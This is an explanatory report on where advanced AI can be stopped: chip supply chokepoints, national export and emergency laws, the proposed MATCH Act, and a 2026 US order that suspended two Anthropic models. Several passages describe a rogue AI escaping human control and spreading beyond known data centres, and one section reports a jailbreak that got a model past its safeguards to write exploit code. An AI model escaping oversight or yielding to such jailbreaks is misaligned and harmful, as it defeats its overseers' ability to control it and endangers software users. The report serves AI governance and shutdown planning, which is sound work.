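# Multinational control of AI chokepoints and the authority to order a coordinated shutdown

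## What a coordinated shutdown would have to stop

In a coordinated shutdown of artificial intelligence (AI), several governments stop specified AI systems, or the hardware they run on, under a common decision. The idea relies on the fact that advanced AI needs a few inputs that have few suppliers and are hard to replace, such as lithography machines and leading-edge chip factories. These inputs are called chokepoints, and a company or government able to stop one is its holder. The holders answer to different governments, so no single authority can stop AI everywhere.

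A bipartisan US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. The bill was still in committee in September 2026, when Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, asked specialists how such a switch might work. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, answered that a local cutoff is probably technically trivial, since somebody can unplug a cable, but that a worldwide one is almost impossible. Much of this difference in difficulty depends on who owns each part of the AI supply chain, and in which country.

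### From lithography machine to running model

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires. Making them starts with a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to form features smaller than a virus on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds this machine, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The main buyer for AI purposes is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories, or fabs, make nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Epoch AI puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced capacity at roughly 90%. Most of those fabs are in Taiwan, though TSMC is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

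Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, all American, design the chips and send the designs to TSMC. A finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive component that comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins the memory and processor in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes TSMC as essentially controlling CoWoS, the main form of this packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025. Stopping either CoWoS packaging or high-bandwidth memory production would therefore affect almost only AI chips, whereas stopping production of TSMC's advanced wafers (the silicon discs that hold the processors) would also affect smartphones.

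One producer, the Chinese company Huawei, is partly outside this chain. Export controls, laws that require a government licence to send listed goods abroad, restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, and its Ascend chips now come from a separate manufacturing chain. These chips made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

Finished chips go into data centres, thousands to a building. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. They use some of it themselves and rent out some as a cloud service. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. For instance, SpaceXAI owns the large Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

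The developer does own the model, a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Training, which sets those numbers, takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Running the model, called inference, means using the finished file to answer questions or carry out tasks. One copy needs far less hardware than training, and copies can run in many places at once. A developer can keep the file and sell access to it, or publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall.

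AI chips need electricity, which has no dominant supplier. Utilities, grid operators and data-centre owners control the supply in each country where the chips are located. A single chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and by late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

### Installed chips and new chips

Stopping chip production would not affect the chips that already exist. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips tripled that year, so about two thirds of the capacity at the end of 2025 had been added during the year. The capacity added each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

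Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the working life of these chips at several years, though the exact figure is disputed. Developers use a leading design for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after its release. If a government stopped the flow of new chips tomorrow, the world's computing power would stay near its present level for years, and each year of delay would raise that level.

Even after the last wafer left the fab, chips would keep reaching customers for two or three months, because wafers still have to be packaged and tested. Chips already in warehouses would add to this supply. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held around 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers.

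The times in the table start when the holder acts, so they exclude any legal or political delay. The ranges in weeks are Epoch AI's estimates of manufacturing lags. The other entries are order-of-magnitude estimates based on how each step works.

| Chokepoint | Main holder | Government | Approximate time to take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Years, if only new deliveries stop, because fabs keep the machines they have |
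| Leading-edge chip fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | 8–14 weeks until the last wafers have become chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 8–16 weeks |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 6–10 weeks |
| Sale of finished chips | Nvidia, AMD and other designers | United States | Days, for chips not yet delivered |
| Data centres and cloud services | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States, and the country where each site stands | Minutes to hours per site |
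| Access to a closed model | Its developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | United States for both of these | Minutes to hours; no effect on copies outside the developer's control |
| Electricity | Utilities, grid operators, data-centre owners | The country where each site stands | Seconds if on-site backup power stops too; otherwise uncertain |

The upper rows act on the flow, over months or years. Only the last three reach a system that is running today.

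### Emergency shutdown and halt on development

Those two speeds correspond to different aims. An emergency shutdown stops particular systems that are doing harm now. A halt on development is a lasting stop to the training of more capable AI, and it may leave existing systems running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) covers a halt in its main text and emergencies in an appendix. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that argues for building the means to halt AI.

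Barnett and colleagues consider emergencies such as a data centre running a rogue AI, meaning one that has escaped human control, or an attacker using AI for a large cyberattack. The authorities would first have to find the hardware, for example by tracing the system's internet address. Meanwhile, they would try to slow its spread by demanding that customers of services it might use, such as cloud providers, online finance and freelance work platforms, prove who they are or that they are human. Circuit breakers on stock markets, power grids and supply chains would limit the damage. If the system runs only in known data centres, switching it off is fairly simple. If it has spread to personal computers, Barnett and colleagues doubt that anyone could stop it. The last resorts they propose for further research are shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic-pulse weapons that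 disable electronics over a wide area, and pervasive cyber weapons. The first two would also disable much besides AI.

A halt needs different tools. The paper lists 35 interventions in six groups:

- chip location, such as tracking shipments and inspecting data centres;
- chip manufacturing, such as restricting equipment or closing fabs;
- monitoring of computing, such as limits on the amount of it a training run may use;
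- monitoring by other means, such as outside testing, whistleblowers and espionage;
- limits on proliferation, such as guarding model weights and restricting open release;
- control of research, such as bans on dangerous lines of work on algorithms.

The paper grades each for technological readiness. Fifteen get "high", meaning no technical hurdle remains, and eight get "low", meaning no working prototype exists. By these grades, governments could already track shipments, inspect data centres, restrict what happens inside them, and shut fabs in a way that rivals could confirm from satellite images and electricity use. Controls built into chips score low, as does any control over consumer computers. The grades are the paper's own preliminary estimates and cover only engineering. A fab may be technically easy to close even if no official has the power to close it.

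Barnett and colleagues expect that governments might not consider a halt until AI has already done serious harm. One of the plans they assess begins with an emergency response and then moves on to worldwide monitoring of chips. If the emergency comes first, it would use up the time needed to build the slower tools.

### Ability, authority and decision

For any off switch to work, someone must be physically able to carry out a shutdown, someone must have the legal power to order it, and whoever has that power must decide to use it. Proposals often fail to distinguish these conditions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its own governance research does separate the ability from the decision. It says humanity would first develop the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, which MIRI calls an off switch, and would then probably use it.

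Engineers know how to disconnect a building from the grid, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system quickly. Disconnection may not shut down a data centre anyway, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The paper also criticises current policy proposals for focusing on who should order a shutdown and neglecting how to carry it out.

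Even with everything else in place, the people responsible may fail to order a shutdown. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives run against using a kill switch, since shutting a system down hurts competitiveness and disrupts operations. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, added that people might have to decide before they have all the information. OpenAI has dealt with this by making a pause the default. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, its responders must pause a suspicious activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. A company can adopt such a rule by itself, but several governments would first have to agree on whose votes count and how many are enough.

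*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sorts shutdown mechanisms by "intervention level", from chips and buildings up to software and communications networks. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people with technical control of the switch, who need not be the developer or owner of the technology. Action at every level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or sever the links between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Stopping a criminal who is misusing a commercial model calls for a narrow action, such as cutting off that customer's access. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, with more coordination and more collateral damage.

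Before giving an order, an official has to know where the incident comes from, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. At a site like Colossus 1, the developer, the owner of the chips and the supplier of power are separate organisations, so an order to the wrong one achieves nothing. Across borders, the government giving the order may also have no authority over the owner.

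### Tasks for one and tasks for all

How many governments must act depends on what they want to stop. Slides by the economist Todd Sandler for the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (2023) list several ways that countries' contributions to a shared good can combine. In a best-shot task, the largest single contribution determines the result, so one capable party is enough. In a weakest-link task, the smallest contribution determines the result, so every party must do its part.

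Chip production is a series of indispensable steps. The step with the least capacity limits output, so stopping any one step stops production. This means that stopping production can be a best-shot task, which one state can accomplish alone. Taiwan could stop it, or nearly stop it, by closing TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. Barnett and colleagues likewise think that one state could, as a last resort, impose a moratorium on new AI chips by itself, and they expect this possibility to push rivals towards an agreement. The argument applies only to the main supply chain, and Huawei's production, which is outside it, would continue.

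For installed chips, by contrast, the computing power still running is a sum over countries, *r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ, which reaches zero only when every term does. Switching off all of it is therefore a weakest-link task. Suppose each country loses *c* for every unit of effort it puts into the shutdown and gains *b* for every unit of the lowest effort any country makes, with *b* greater than *c*. If all the others shut down fully, a country gains by joining them. If one refuses, the others lose *c* for each unit of effort and gain nothing. Each country's best reply is to match the lowest effort among the others, so universal action and universal inaction are both stable. Which one results depends on how confident each country is that the others will act. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) proposes a remedy for games of this kind, in which players commit in advance to a rule that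 sets their own contribution according to what the others contribute, and finds that matching the lowest contribution stands out among such rules. States have no contract that executes itself, so an agreement between them would have to provide that confidence some other way.

Better hardware could make a coordinated shutdown easier. Nitzberg suggests chips that stop working unless an authorised signal arrives every minute, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar operating licence in 2024. Whoever issued the signal could stop chips in many countries at once by withholding it. The countries with access to such chips would first have to make sure all new ones had the mechanism, and the millions already installed would still lack it.

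How completely a shutdown must cover installed chips depends on what it has to stop. If a rogue system can survive on a handful of machines, a single country can defeat the shutdown by leaving them on. A halt on frontier training can tolerate some gaps, because each training run needs so many chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Those two governments could therefore stop most large training runs by acting together, and a small country that stayed out might have too few chips to carry one out.

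## Who can stop the making of new AI chips

New AI chips depend on companies in the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Each company could withhold something the others need, such as a machine, a spare part or a stack of memory. Their governments have laws that let them order this, but legislators wrote most of those laws to keep goods from particular countries. A production stop would have to keep goods from everyone, including allies and domestic buyers.

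### ASML and its suppliers

By May 2024 ASML had shipped more than 200 EUV machines, at over €200 million each, according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished. If deliveries stopped, TSMC would still have its existing machines, so its output would level off over the following years but would not fall.

ASML could also withhold spare parts, software updates and engineers. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's parts, but didn't specify how quickly. That would depend largely on the parts a customer has in stock. Some customers, including TSMC, also have joint service contracts and do part of the routine maintenance themselves. Even so, withdrawing service would probably cut output within weeks or months, far sooner than stopping deliveries of new machines would.

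Withdrawing toolmakers' staff may not be enough to stop a chip factory. In October 2022, American toolmakers pulled their staff out of YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker, after the US government tightened its export rules, and YMTC kept producing. But YMTC had no EUV machines, which need the most maintenance.

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports under the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, which covers civilian goods that also have military uses. EUV machines need a licence even for Taiwan and South Korea. The regulation also covers listed software, including software sent electronically, and member states can add national controls for public security reasons. The Dutch government can revoke licences it has already granted, and in late 2023 it partly revoked one for two models bound for China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).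 The law is weaker on servicing. A machine in Taiwan has already left Dutch jurisdiction, and the EU's rules on technical assistance mainly concern weapons and military uses. An engineer already in Taiwan, using parts already stored there, might therefore be free to keep servicing machines.

A second Dutch law, the Goods Availability Act of 1952, works faster. In September 2025 the economy minister used it to take power over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. The order took effect at once, and the minister suspended the order in November. But Parliament passed the act to secure supplies in an emergency, so an order to withhold machines would stretch its purpose.

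ASML depends on the German companies Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for its EUV machines, and Trumpf, which makes the laser. Its own subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, makes the light source. ASML needs all three to finish a new machine, but machines already in fabs would run until a mirror or laser part needed replacing. Shipments from Germany to the Netherlands normally need no licence, because both are in the EU's single market. Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act lets the economy ministry block a single transaction to protect essential security interests, but such an order lapses after six months unless a regulation replaces it. The United States could restrict Cymer's exports directly under its own law. Any of these steps would take a long time to reduce the supply of chips, because they act on the machines that make the chips.

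### The reports of a remote switch

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to its sources, ASML could force a shutoff remotely, as part of the machines' regular servicing and updates. After American officials raised the danger of an invasion with Dutch and Taiwanese officials, ASML reassured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines. The Dutch government also ran simulations of an invasion to assess the risk.

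ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment to Bloomberg, and ASML also declined to comment to The Next Web (2024). The Next Web noted that ASML's website describes embedded software that controls all its lithography systems, and thought the code might well include a kill switch. This is a guess, since nearly every modern machine tool runs on such software. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had earlier told CNN that an invasion would leave TSMC's factory "non-operable". He could have meant a deliberate switch, or only that a fab soon fails without foreign parts and support.

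Neither company appears to have confirmed or denied the report since. The closest thing to a later statement was ASML's argument in June 2026 that nobody could operate an EUV machine without its knowledge, because the machines need constant servicing. This fits what Bloomberg's sources said about spare parts, but it is not evidence of a remote switch.

If the switch exists, ASML could use it to stop the printing of new wafers within hours, though wafers past their last EUV layer could still be finished into chips. The switch seems to be meant as a defence against the seizure of a fab, in which case TSMC would cooperate with ASML. It would be less reliable against TSMC's wishes, since TSMC could disconnect its machines from ASML's network beforehand and keep them running for a while with stored parts. Bloomberg's sources did not name a law under which the Dutch government could order ASML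 to use the switch.

### TSMC, the memory makers and the chip designers

TSMC could start no more wafers, but those already in production would take another 8 to 14 weeks to become chips, according to the Epoch AI estimates above. If it instead stopped every step at once, including packaging, output would end the same day, but TSMC would lose part of the work in progress.

Taiwan's government has a similar choice. Its Foreign Trade Act requires permits to export listed strategic high-tech commodities. Most AI chips made in Taiwan are exported, so refusing permits would hold up deliveries within days, but the fabs would keep running and finished chips would pile up on the island. To close the fabs themselves, the president would probably need to issue an emergency decree. The constitution allows this, after a cabinet resolution, to avert imminent danger to the state or the people, but the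 decree lapses unless the legislature ratifies it within ten days. Taiwan would be suspending its most important industry, so its government would need much more than legal authority.

South Korea could stop AI chips with less damage to other industries, because few other products use high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung send much of this memory to Taiwan for packaging. If South Korea stopped the exports, TSMC could not complete its AI processors once its stock of memory ran out, and Micron could not soon replace the lost supply. South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires permits to export strategic goods, although the trade ministry would probably have to add this memory to its list first. To stop production as well, the president could issue emergency economic orders in a grave crisis, subject to the National Assembly's approval.

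Japan has shown that an export order can take effect within days, even between friendly countries. On 1 July 2019, its government announced that three chemicals used in chips and displays would need individual licences for export to South Korea. One was photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer. The rule took effect three days later. Korean chipmakers drew on their stocks and found other sources, and their fabs did not stop. Any effect on output would have been delayed until the stocks ran out.

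The American chip designers could stop ordering wafers and withhold design files and finished chips. They also supply the drivers and other software that chips need, but chips already in service would keep working with the versions they have. The US Commerce Department can stop an export by sending a company a letter that immediately imposes a licence requirement. In May 2025 it used such letters to stop the makers of chip-design software from selling to China, and lifted the restriction in early July.

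US export law can deny chips to almost any foreign country, but it gives no clear power to deny them to American companies, because a sale by Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is not an export. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. The president could try to block the chips as they arrive from Taiwan. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act permits this after the declaration of an emergency, but only if the threat comes wholly or substantially from abroad. A dangerous model made in California might not meet that condition.

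### How American law reaches foreign companies

The United States can also use extraterritorial rules to give orders to companies in other countries. Its Export Administration Regulations apply to foreign-made products in two main cases.

- Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the product falls under US jurisdiction if American software or technology produced it directly, or if it comes from a plant whose main equipment was itself the product of such technology.
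- Under the *de minimis* rule, it falls under US jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%.

A further rule forbids American citizens and residents to support advanced chipmaking in China, whoever employs them.

These rules cover most of the supply chain. ASML's EUV machines contain a light source made in San Diego. Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip tools, uses American components and technology. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix make their chips with tools from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so the Commerce Department can treat the chips as direct products of US technology. A company that disobeys risks fines and the loss of American parts, which few could replace.

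The best-known use of the rule was against Huawei. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended it to chips made to Huawei's designs. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and made its last shipments in mid-September. The American order therefore took about four months to end production in Taiwan for one customer, even without objection from the Taiwanese government. Since December 2024 the United States has used the same approach to keep high-bandwidth memory, including Korean memory, out of China.

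The United States exempted chipmaking equipment shipped from the Netherlands and Japan when it extended the direct product rule in 2024, because both countries had their own controls. The exemption is now in dispute.

### The MATCH Act

On 2 April 2026 a bipartisan group introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. It would set allies a deadline for adopting the American restrictions on chipmaking tools for China. American officials would have 60 days to list the equipment and Chinese fabs covered, and would begin talks with the allies at once. If an ally had not adopted equivalent controls after 150 days, American officials would have to impose American controls on its companies. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export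 discretion* reports that the bill names five Chinese chip companies as restricted by statute, so officials would no longer decide whether to list them.

The bill would lower the *de minimis* threshold to zero, so any controlled American content would bring a foreign machine under US jurisdiction. It would also cover any foreign machine that contains a chip, as nearly all modern machines do, on the presumption that American technology helped to make the chip. Its definition of servicing includes remote work, diagnosis, training and updates to software or firmware, which is how ASML keeps its machines running. Existing fabs in China would stay exempt if their owners and ultimate parents have their headquarters outside the countries of concern, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

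A rewritten version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies more time, 240 days with one possible extension of 60 days. It replaces a flat policy of denying licences with a presumption of denial. It also explains how the US government could control a Dutch machine indirectly, by restricting what ASML may do with essential American components or by ending the exemptions that allies now have. When the controls took effect, the Commerce Department would write to the foreign companies' chief executives to explain their duties and the penalties. Both versions would expire after five years.

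The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond American borders. Its foreign ministry says each country sets its own export rules, and told POLITICO that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). In June, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had already come away from talks in Washington visibly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). This was Dutch ministers' second trip there over the bill in a short period. Despite the dispute, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply, that same week.

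The Dutch have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and in September 2023, after an agreement with Washington and Tokyo, they began to restrict the next most advanced machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. They also have much to lose. Stanciuc puts China's share of ASML's revenue at nearly a third for last year, and Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, puts it at about a fifth. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. ASML would have to break its service contracts for machines it has already sold, and Reiners expects that China might retaliate against the Netherlands. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster.

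The bill's supporters answer that controls with gaps achieve little and that American toolmakers already face limits that ASML does not. They have a point, since a Chinese fab that cannot buy an American machine gains from being able to buy a Dutch or Japanese one. But the United States secured Dutch controls on EUV machines, the most important machines in the supply chain, through pressure and agreement, without a law that overrode Dutch law. A coordinated shutdown would need Dutch officials to act quickly and go further than ever before. They would have less reason to do so if Washington had just overridden them, and ASML would have good reason to redesign its machines without American parts.

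The bill had not become law by late November. Its sponsor offered the text again in June, as an amendment in the US House of Representatives (2026), and Reiners expected Congress to fold it into the annual defence bill after new revelations about the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Reiners also thinks the White House would have some freedom in how strictly to enforce it. Even if fully enforced, it would restrict sales only to countries of concern, so TSMC could go on buying every machine it wanted. The same legal technique could in principle cover machines in Taiwan or Korea, but the Commerce Department would have to write new rules. The periods in the MATCH Act suggest that such a process takes between five and ten months from enactment to the first controls when allies resist.

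### China's separate supply

A stop ordered by the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea would have little effect on production of Huawei's Ascend chips, which are made in Chinese fabs, mainly those of the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it makes seven-nanometre-class chips with older DUV machines, printing different patterns on the same wafer in separate passes. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, call this inefficient and hard to scale. Each extra pass adds another chance of a defect, and the method becomes less and less competitive at five nanometres and below, where the best AI chips are made. The American ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to China also limits Huawei's output.

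China is working on its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers, who modeled it on older machines. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and the government's target for working chips was 2028.

In June 2026, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that Washington believed one of the company's EUV machines could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped such a machine to China, nor any part designed specially for one. ASML makes few of these machines, each weighing about 180 tonnes, and argued that nobody could move one unnoticed. American officials also anonymously accused the company of exporting EUV-related equipment, which it denies. They declined to give Bloomberg their evidence because of its sensitivity.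 Gore-Langton notes that Washington had voiced such suspicions before without producing proof.

If the accusation were true, the one machine would be less than half a percent of those ASML had shipped by 2024, and it might not run for long without parts and engineers from ASML. Its value would be in what Chinese engineers could learn from it. Gilli and colleagues think they could learn a good deal about individual components and some of the design choices. But they would not gain the experience of making thousands of parts work together within tolerances often smaller than an atom, the network of suppliers, or the ability to maintain the machine. A stolen machine would therefore speed up the Chinese programme but would not create a second source of EUV machines.

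The Chinese chain depends on foreign machines, made by ASML, that are already in Chinese fabs. If the Dutch government or the MATCH Act stopped the servicing of these machines, Huawei's supply might shrink. No one has tested how long SMIC's own engineers could keep them running, though YMTC's experience suggests they could do so for some time. Unless the servicing ends or China consents, a production stop covers about 94% of AI chips.

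### One month, one year, three years

How much a stop would change can be worked out roughly from Epoch AI's figures. Take the end of 2025 as the starting point and call the world's installed AI computing power on that day 100. It had tripled during the year, so about 67 of the 100 were new. The amount added each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, which means that by the end of December additions were running at about 102 a year. If that growth continued, the installed stock after *t* years would be

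*S*(*t*) = 100 + 111 × (2.5^*t* − 1),

where 111 is 102 divided by the natural logarithm of 2.5.

The table compares this path with three kinds of stop. In the first, ASML delivers no new machines, and chip output stays at its rate on the day the stop begins. In the second, fabs start no new wafers but finish those in production, which takes about two and a half months. In the third, every step from wafer to delivery stops immediately. The figures do not account for legal delay, chips that wear out or Huawei's continuing production.

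| Time after the stop | No stop | No new lithography machines | No new wafers | Every step ends at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 109 | 108 | 109 | 100 |
| 1 year | 267 | 202 | 123 | 100 |
| 3 years | about 1,700 | 405 | 123 | 100 |

A stop on new wafers has no effect on the world's computing power in the first month, because all the chips that arrive come from earlier wafers. Even the most abrupt stop leaves the world with only 8% less computing power after a month than it would otherwise have had. After a year, a stop on new wafers leaves the world with less than half the computing power it would otherwise have had, and after three years with about a fourteenth.

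The three-year figure depends heavily on the assumption that output would otherwise keep growing 2.5-fold a year, which shortages of power, money or fab capacity could prevent. If output had stayed level, the stock would have reached 405, and the stop on wafers would have cut it by about 70%. The figures in the lithography machines column are probably too low, since TSMC could switch some of its capacity from smartphone chips to AI chips, and designers could get more computing power out of each wafer.

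Wear would reduce the stock of chips slowly. If a tenth of the chips failed every year, the stock of 123 would still be about 90 after three years. Chips held in warehouses would also make little difference, since Nvidia's reported stock of H200 chips equalled about 3.5% of all the AI chips shipped by the end of 2025.

Huawei matters more. If its chips supplied 6% of the computing power added in 2025, they added about 4 on this scale. If the rest of the world immediately stopped making AI chips and Huawei continued at that rate for three years, selling only in China, China's stock would rise from about 10 to 22, and its share of the world's computing power from a tenth to a fifth. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so the real rise might be smaller, unless Huawei also expanded. Washington is unlikely to accept such a shift for long, so a lasting stop probably needs China's agreement.

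If the stock of AI chips kept growing at the same pace through 2026, ordering a stop to production in December 2026 instead of December 2025 would leave a stock about 2.7 times as large.

Stopping chip production would not help in an emergency, because a rogue system would run on chips already installed. It would be much more useful for a halt on development, since it limits how large future training runs can become, and a few governments could do it without inspecting anyone's data centre. The 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 would still be enough for a hundred training projects with 200,000 chips each, and developers would keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. To end such projects rather than just cap their size, a government would have to act on the data centres where the chips are running.

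## Who can switch off AI that is already running

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, out of service worldwide by sending one letter. No official entered a data centre, and no other government took part. Anthropic had released the two models, both versions of the same underlying model, three days earlier. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to anyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence work.

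### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the Treasury secretary, and the order followed within about a day, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

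At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to export either model to any country or to release it to any "foreign person", even one inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes in full the sentence imposing this requirement. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

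Lutnick had not barred Americans from using the models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may record users' citizenship, according to HSF Kramer. A second order with the same wording might therefore leave the models running for verified Americans.

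The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it a narrow technique that had found a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later tried the exploit on at least eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce it.

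Lutnick's letter gave a different reason. Officials feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to a copy of the letter cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

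Anthropic's account is better documented than the government's. Outsiders can repeat its tests, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter in its support, while the government published no technical evidence. The government's motives were also in doubt, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Still, the jailbreak worked, and Anthropic had to train a new safeguard to stop it.

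On 26 June, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organisations, which he could change at any time. Fable 5 stayed barred, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. By then Anthropic's new safeguard blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks.

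### How an export rule became a shutdown order

The Commerce Department used the same kind of letter it had used in 2025 against the makers of chip-design software. The order worked in five steps.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department control exports of civilian technology that also has military uses.
2. The department's regulations let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, known as an "is informed" letter, without public consultation.
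3. Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in certain listed countries, and a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.
4. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it is how the order reached users and employees on American soil.
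5. Without a licence, any further supply to a foreign person would expose Anthropic to criminal and civil penalties.

Officials normally send such letters about specific buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national. The regulation on military intelligence applies only to certain countries, so it fits badly with an order that also shut out Canadians and Germans. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence the department had and whether it had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires before the department names an emerging technology. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the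 same capability.

A more basic doubt is whether using a model remotely is an export at all. Someone who uses Fable 5 from Toronto sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and receives text. The weights stay where they are. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers what the department might be controlling:

- If it is the weights, export law fits well, but the order would affect only foreign staff who handle them, and ordinary users could carry on.
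- If it is dangerous output, such as instructions for a cyberattack, the law arguably applies, because the regulations cover information needed to develop controlled items. A ban on all output would then need the further argument that Anthropic's filters cannot separate the dangerous part.
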